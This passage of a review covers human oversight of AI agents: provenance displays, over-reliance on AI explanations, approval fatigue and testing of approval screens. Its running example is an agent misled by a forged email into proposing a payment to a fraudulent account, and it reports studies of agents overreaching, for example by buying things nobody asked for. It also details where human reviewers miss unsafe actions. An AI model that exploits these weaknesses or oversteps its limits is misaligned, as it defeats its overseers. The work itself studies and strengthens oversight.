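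Participants opened at least one source for 318 of the 1,232 responses that included sources (26%), and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. When participants opened a source, they took about twice as long and did better. On questions that Theta got wrong, they answered correctly 37% of the time after opening a source and 24% of the time when they did not. People still accepted most wrong answers after looking at a source. Participants chose when to open sources, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

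Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One had more than two thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was contradictory, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. This is some reason to expect approvers to notice the mismatch when a screen shows account C next to account B. But the evidence comes from only three questions, and most people accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction.

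### PaperTrail

Displays that link individual claims to evidence can make people less trusting without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. The interface marks unsupported claims and shows what the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used it to edit AI-written text about Mars missions, and did a second editing task with ordinary citations that opened the source passage.

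Trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations. To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted how much of the AI's text people changed:

reliance = 1 − (number of word edits / number of words in the longer version)

Scores averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations, where 1 means that someone changed nothing. Neither this difference nor the difference in people's confidence in the final text was significant. People also found PaperTrail harder to use.

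Time pressure may explain part of the gap between trust and behavior. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and one participant wrote that the time limit had made them depend on the AI more. The measure of reliance counts edits rather than corrected errors, so a person who checked every claim, found them all sound and changed nothing would appear to rely on the AI completely. At least one participant made no edits but questioned the system to verify its answers. The result is therefore stronger evidence that stated trust is a poor substitute for observing behavior than that claim-level provenance has no effect.

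### The dispute over explanations

Developers often hope that explanations will help people catch an AI's mistakes, because the explanation for a wrong answer should look wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI and people were about equally accurate, because in earlier studies the AI had been much more accurate and people could do well by accepting all its answers.

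People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In a pilot test, the harmful effect was weaker when the display also highlighted words supporting the opposite answer. This is similar to showing an approver the evidence for account B as well as account C.

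*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this result is not inevitable. In its cost-benefit account, a person who receives an AI's suggestion can do the task alone, verify the suggestion or accept it unchecked. People tend to choose the option that seems to best balance benefits, such as a correct result or a bonus, against drawbacks, mainly time and mental effort. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes verification sufficiently easier. An argument about a passage of text can take as much effort to check as the original question, so it gives people little reason to stop accepting suggestions unchecked.

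Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people. An AI suggested one of four exits from a maze and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was the path it had supposedly taken.

| What changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted path added, small and medium mazes | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path added, large mazes | Lower |
| Written directions ("left, up, right") in place of the highlighted path | Higher, and about the same as with no explanation |
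| Path turned blue after illegally crossing a wall, large mazes | None among 15 people |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze, up from 1 cent | Lower |

The account had also predicted a benefit in medium mazes, but none was found. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough, but researchers could explain away almost any failed prediction this way unless they measure the effort involved separately. Their fifth study partly does this by estimating how much money an explanation was worth to people. People valued explanations more in harder mazes and when the explanations were easier to understand.

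Mazes are a favorable case because a wrong path had to cross a wall, so people could see the mistake in the explanation itself. A wrong rationale such as "Paying the account in Arden's latest email" contains no such visible error. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarizes Fok and Weld's similar argument that explanations rarely improve joint performance because they don't help people verify the AI's answer. The two sets of results are compatible because the highlighted paths let people see mistakes, whereas many explanations only give reasons for the AI's answer.

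### Newer tests of cheaper checking

Putting the evidence in the same window as the answer should make the answer easier to check. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence*, using a fact-checking task with 208 people. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict, how certain the AI was, and two documents they could click to open. They could use the verdict or ask for more research.

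In Warren and colleagues' study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. This is far more checking than Kim and colleagues observed, as the cost-benefit account would predict, but the tasks also differed. Warren and colleagues' participants had up to five minutes per claim and had to decide whether the AI's verdict was good enough to use.

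When the AI also gave a written explanation, people opened fewer documents. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% or 57% with one, depending on the type of explanation. But people did not clearly accept more wrong verdicts. They accepted 36% of them without an explanation and 32% or 39% with one. Every group had access to the documents, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes the documents helped people catch.

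*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of help more directly. Its 162 participants judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about science. About 30% of these facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an explanation by a language model. The last column below is an estimate based on the other figures and the 30% error rate.

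| Help provided | Time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. Those with the AI explanation accepted almost every right answer and most of the wrong ones. The three paragraphs saved time without this drawback, although the full article may have been better for lists and summaries.

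The explanations were quick to read, but the answers were still hard to verify because people in that group couldn't open the article and had nothing to compare the explanation with. The researchers had also told them that a different AI would check the answer, but had asked that AI to justify it. Some of the overreliance may come from that description. An approval screen that calls an agent's own rationale a "check" could mislead people in the same way.

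### What the account predicts for provenance

For an approver, the cost-benefit account suggests a simple rule. Checking is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the approver's estimate of the chance that the proposal is wrong, and d is their estimate of the chance that a check would reveal the error. L is the approver's loss from a wrong approval, and c is the cost of checking, both in dollars. Suppose an approver thinks that one proposal in 100 is wrong, a check would catch 90% of errors, and the loss would be 4,180 dollars. The check is then worth making if it costs less than about 38 dollars. After hundreds of correct payments, the approver may put the chance of an error at one in 10,000, which lowers that limit to about 38 cents. The limit is even lower if the company bears the whole loss.

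A provenance display can lower c. A line that reads "Email: account C. Supplier record: account B" works like the path that turns blue, because the approver can see the conflict immediately. A 200-step log is closer to the written directions, since the approver still has to work out what it means. Influence scores also leave that work to the approver, because a high score for the bank note doesn't show that the note conflicts with the supplier record. A provenance graph might even backfire. *VArify* (2026) cites a study by Li and others in which experts on knowledge graphs could over-trust wrong AI outputs that came with helpful-looking visualizations.

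The account also predicts that provenance will help most in long runs, which are hard to check without it. The Cumulative Consent Ledger trial found no advantage over a plain log for violations that depended on a chain of steps, but it was too small to settle the question.

The value of d matters as much as the effort of checking. A link from account C to the invoice email makes one check almost effortless, but that check can only confirm that the email contains account C. If the note is a forgery, d is close to zero. The web pages in Kim and colleagues' experiment were mostly accurate, so opening them could expose a wrong answer, whereas in the Arden run the agent's source is itself the problem. The encouraging results on sources therefore apply to a link to the supplier record, but not to a link to the email.

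Approvers at work may also check less than these participants did. In the experiments by Kim, Vasconcelos, Warren and Irons and their colleagues, between 20% and 50% of the AI's answers were wrong, and an agent that was wrong that often would not stay in use for long. A general warning could in theory keep p from falling too low, but Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence for such warnings. In one trial they review, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect errors. For Arden, the equivalent would be a warning that appears only when an account number comes from an outside email.

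## Deciding when to show provenance and testing that it helps

An approver can move quickly through most payments if a warning appears only when the account number comes from an outside email. This matters because the approver's attention is limited and every request uses some of it. A developer therefore has to decide which requests a person should see, how much provenance to show with each, and how to test whether the provenance helps.

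### How often people approve by default

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A test with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a model that checks each action automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not risking their own files, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier.

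People are more critical of plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though some of those users may just want a better plan. The Arden agent wrote "Pay 4,180 dollars to Arden's new account, C" two steps before it proposed the payment, and a user might question that sentence more readily than a prompt to approve the payment.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, perhaps because heavy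 users both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review. These results are self-reported, but they suggest that giving approvers something specific to check helps more than general warnings about risk.

Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31, the permission prompt gave too little information about what the command would do.

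Asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent the reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of actions, which was the best setting, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. These results depend on the assumed fatigue curve, so they show what could happen, not which setting is best for real people. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh.

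### When users write the rules

Another way to save attention is to let people decide in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study of 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

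One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, for the participants to decide. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time, including writing rules |
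|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automatic review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User-written rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

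The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Every private-information action that day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor measure of protection.

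The study involved no real money, and some of the overreach was harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

For Arden, the rule "ask before any payment" would have the approver review the payment to account C as usual, while "never pay an account that appears only in an outside email" would block the payment without asking. Yan suggests that software could propose narrow rules like the second after noticing a pattern in the user's approvals. However, Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust, so fifty quick approvals of supplier payments would be a bad reason to stop asking about them.

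### When to ask during a long task

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) offers a model for scheduling checks in a task with many steps. Users who find a wrong result usually go back to find the first mistake, correct it and wait while the agent redoes the rest. Frequent checks take time, but a late check can mean a long search and a lot of repeated work.

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

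T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × R(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + R(m − 1)]

R(x) is the shortest expected time to finish from step x, and the sum covers every step m where the first error could occur. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, which always has a check, to find the best schedule. In one example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and each part of the process takes one unit of time per step. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the best schedule has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

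Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people on simulated shopping, image-editing and game tasks. Scheduled checks cut average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds, and 39 people preferred them. The benefit came mostly from early errors, where scheduled checks cut completion time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% for errors in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late ones.

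The model includes only time and assumes that users recognize an error when they see one. It doesn't suit the Arden payment, because nobody can take back and redo a payment to a forger, and account C looks like any other account number. Zhou and colleagues leave losses other than time, and mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, to future work. For Arden, a developer could combine an early check of the plan with a mandatory check before the payment.

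### If one request in a hundred is unsafe

In the trial of the Cumulative Consent Ledger, half of the requests were unsafe. The table applies the trial's refusal rates to 1,000 requests of which only 10 are unsafe. For example, people using the Ledger refused 91 of 120 unsafe actions and 17 of 120 legitimate ones. At those rates, they would stop 10 × 91/120 = 7.6 unsafe actions and refuse 990 × 17/120 = 140 legitimate ones.

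| Out of 1,000 requests | Conventional prompt | Ledger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped, out of 10 | 4.5 | 7.6 | About 3 more |
| Legitimate actions refused, out of 990 | 82.5 | 140.3 | About 58 more |
| Reviewing time | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours | About 4.7 hours more |
| Refusals that are correct | 5.2% | 5.1% | Almost none |

With either screen, about 19 of every 20 refusals would be mistakes. The times are rough estimates because each is a median multiplied by 1,000, and a few very slow decisions would raise the real total.

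Whether the Ledger is worth using depends on how much money an unsafe action would lose. If each one would lose 4,180 dollars, stopping three more saves about 12,900 dollars. At 60 dollars an hour, the extra reviewing costs about 280 dollars, so the Ledger pays for itself if an unnecessary refusal costs less than about 220 dollars. If the average loss were 50 dollars, the saving would not cover the extra reviewing.

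The rates themselves would probably change if unsafe requests were rare. Psychologists have studied this in visual search, such as searches for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people become less inclined to report one. They find fewer targets, raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which the proportion of targets people missed quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn.

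Approving a payment differs from searching an image, but a similar shift would lower the values in the first three rows of the table for both screens. The gap between the screens could shrink or grow. The fourfold increase can't be applied directly to the trial, because four times the conventional prompt's 55% would be more than 100%. Each participant made only 12 decisions, so the trial couldn't show what happens after hundreds of safe requests.

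### Dividing the work

Approvers refuse fewer legitimate requests if software removes the clear cases first. Suppose automatic rules correctly allow 900 of the legitimate requests, leaving the approver with 100, of which 10 are unsafe. At the trial's rates, approvers using the Ledger would still stop 7.6 unsafe actions, but they would refuse only about 13 legitimate ones and spend 55 minutes instead of 9.2 hours. About 37% of their refusals would be correct. The rules have to be reliable, though, because if they also allowed four of the unsafe actions, approvers using the Ledger would stop about 4.5 of the remaining six, no more than approvers using the conventional prompt stopped without any rules.

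Existing systems differ in which actions need a person's approval. *PegasusAI Studio* lets its agents edit the user's project folders freely but asks before they write elsewhere, since such a write could change the agents' own permissions. It always asks before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off routine confirmations. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends fixed rules for sorting actions by risk, because untrusted text could cause a language model to classify a dangerous request as harmless. It also advises limiting any standing permission to a specific command or resource. Anthropic, by contrast, uses a model to sort actions, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

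For supplier payments, the division could look like this.

| Case | Who decides | Provenance needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads an invoice or supplier record | Software allows it | The log, with the full text |
| The account matches a record that no agent has changed, and the amount matches a purchase order | Software allows it, up to a set limit | The source of each argument |
| The account appears only in an outside email | Software blocks it, and staff telephone the supplier | The source of the account, next to the supplier record |
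| Someone changed the supplier record after a recent email | A person | The change, the email and who approved the change |
| The log lacks the source of the account | A person | A clear statement of what is missing |

None of these cases needs an influence score or a replay. Those methods take many extra model calls, so they make sense only if an action is consequential and the result could change the decision. The mismatch between accounts B and C is enough to stop the Arden payment, whatever a replay shows. A replay would be more useful if an agent proposed replacing a major supplier after reading 40 documents, and no single argument showed why. If the agent no longer proposed this once one anonymous review was removed, the approver would know to investigate that review.

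However the work is divided, the software must execute exactly the action the approver reviewed. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) requires this of any approval meant to protect the user.

### An acceptance test

Before people see a provenance display, the developer should test whether the software behind it finds known causes. The developer can plant a false account number in an email, in two emails, in the agent's memory or in the supplier table, and check whether the software traces the payment back to it. Some runs should include a false number that the agent ignores, because software that lists every suspicious number as a cause would otherwise get a perfect score. Rerunning the agent without the planted number shows whether it changed the payment. The developer should then count the causes the software missed and those it identified wrongly.

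The next stage tests the screens on people. A linked display and a plain log should contain the same facts, as in the Ledger trial. A third screen, which that trial lacked, should show the action and the user's original restriction without any history, to isolate the effect of showing the history.

Some displays should be wrong. One might attribute account C to the supplier record, and another might leave out the email. Suppose people approve 24.2% of unsafe actions when the Ledger's statement is true, as in the trial, and 90% when it is false, which is an invented figure. If a share e of the statements about unsafe actions is false, the overall rate is

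(1 − e) × 24.2% + e × 90%

The Ledger would lose its advantage over the plain log (32.5%) once e reached about 13%. In the system test by Hossain and colleagues, the monitor missed or could not judge 13 of 120 violations (10.8%). A missed violation doesn't always produce a false statement, but 10.8% is close enough to 13% to make this part of the test essential.

The test needs many requests if unsafe ones are as rare as they are in practice. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the log and the Ledger, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 455 unsafe decisions per screen, and the trial had 120. If 1% of requests are unsafe, that means 45,500 requests per screen. One practical design gives each of 455 people 100 requests, with a single unsafe one late in the session, which would take about an hour per person. A smaller group could see unsafe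 requests much more often, to show how much their rarity affects the results.

The test should record unsafe approvals, unnecessary refusals, time and confidence for every screen. The developer should set acceptable limits in advance, based on the consequences of the actions the agent will take. More unnecessary refusals are acceptable on a screen for large payments than on one for calendar invitations.

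### Signs of failure

A display that passes the test can still fail months later. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list several warning signs:

- People review requests faster, but their approval rate stays the same.
- They spend no more time on complicated requests than on simple ones.
- They disagree with the agent less and less.
- They don't look for more evidence when the stakes rise.

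Each sign could have a harmless cause, since people also get faster with practice and may disagree less because the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest planting known errors in the agent's ordinary output and checking whether people catch them. A planted payment request must never be able to run. Planted errors should also be rare, because frequent ones would lead people to expect errors, making the screen look more effective than it is.

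Planting errors measures how well reviewers catch them, but it may not improve reviewers' attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tested seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Monitoring reviewers also has risks, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, because an employer could use the data to judge staff, and people may start working just to score well on the measure.

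Comparing the measures can reveal other problems. If unsafe approvals fall while refusals of legitimate actions rise just as much, the display has made people more cautious without helping them distinguish unsafe actions from legitimate ones. If confidence rises and accuracy doesn't, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their new interface, the display may be reassuring people about errors they have missed. The clearest reason to withdraw a display is that its false or incomplete statements lead people to approve more unsafe actions than they would with no provenance, and occur often enough to cancel the benefit of its correct ones.
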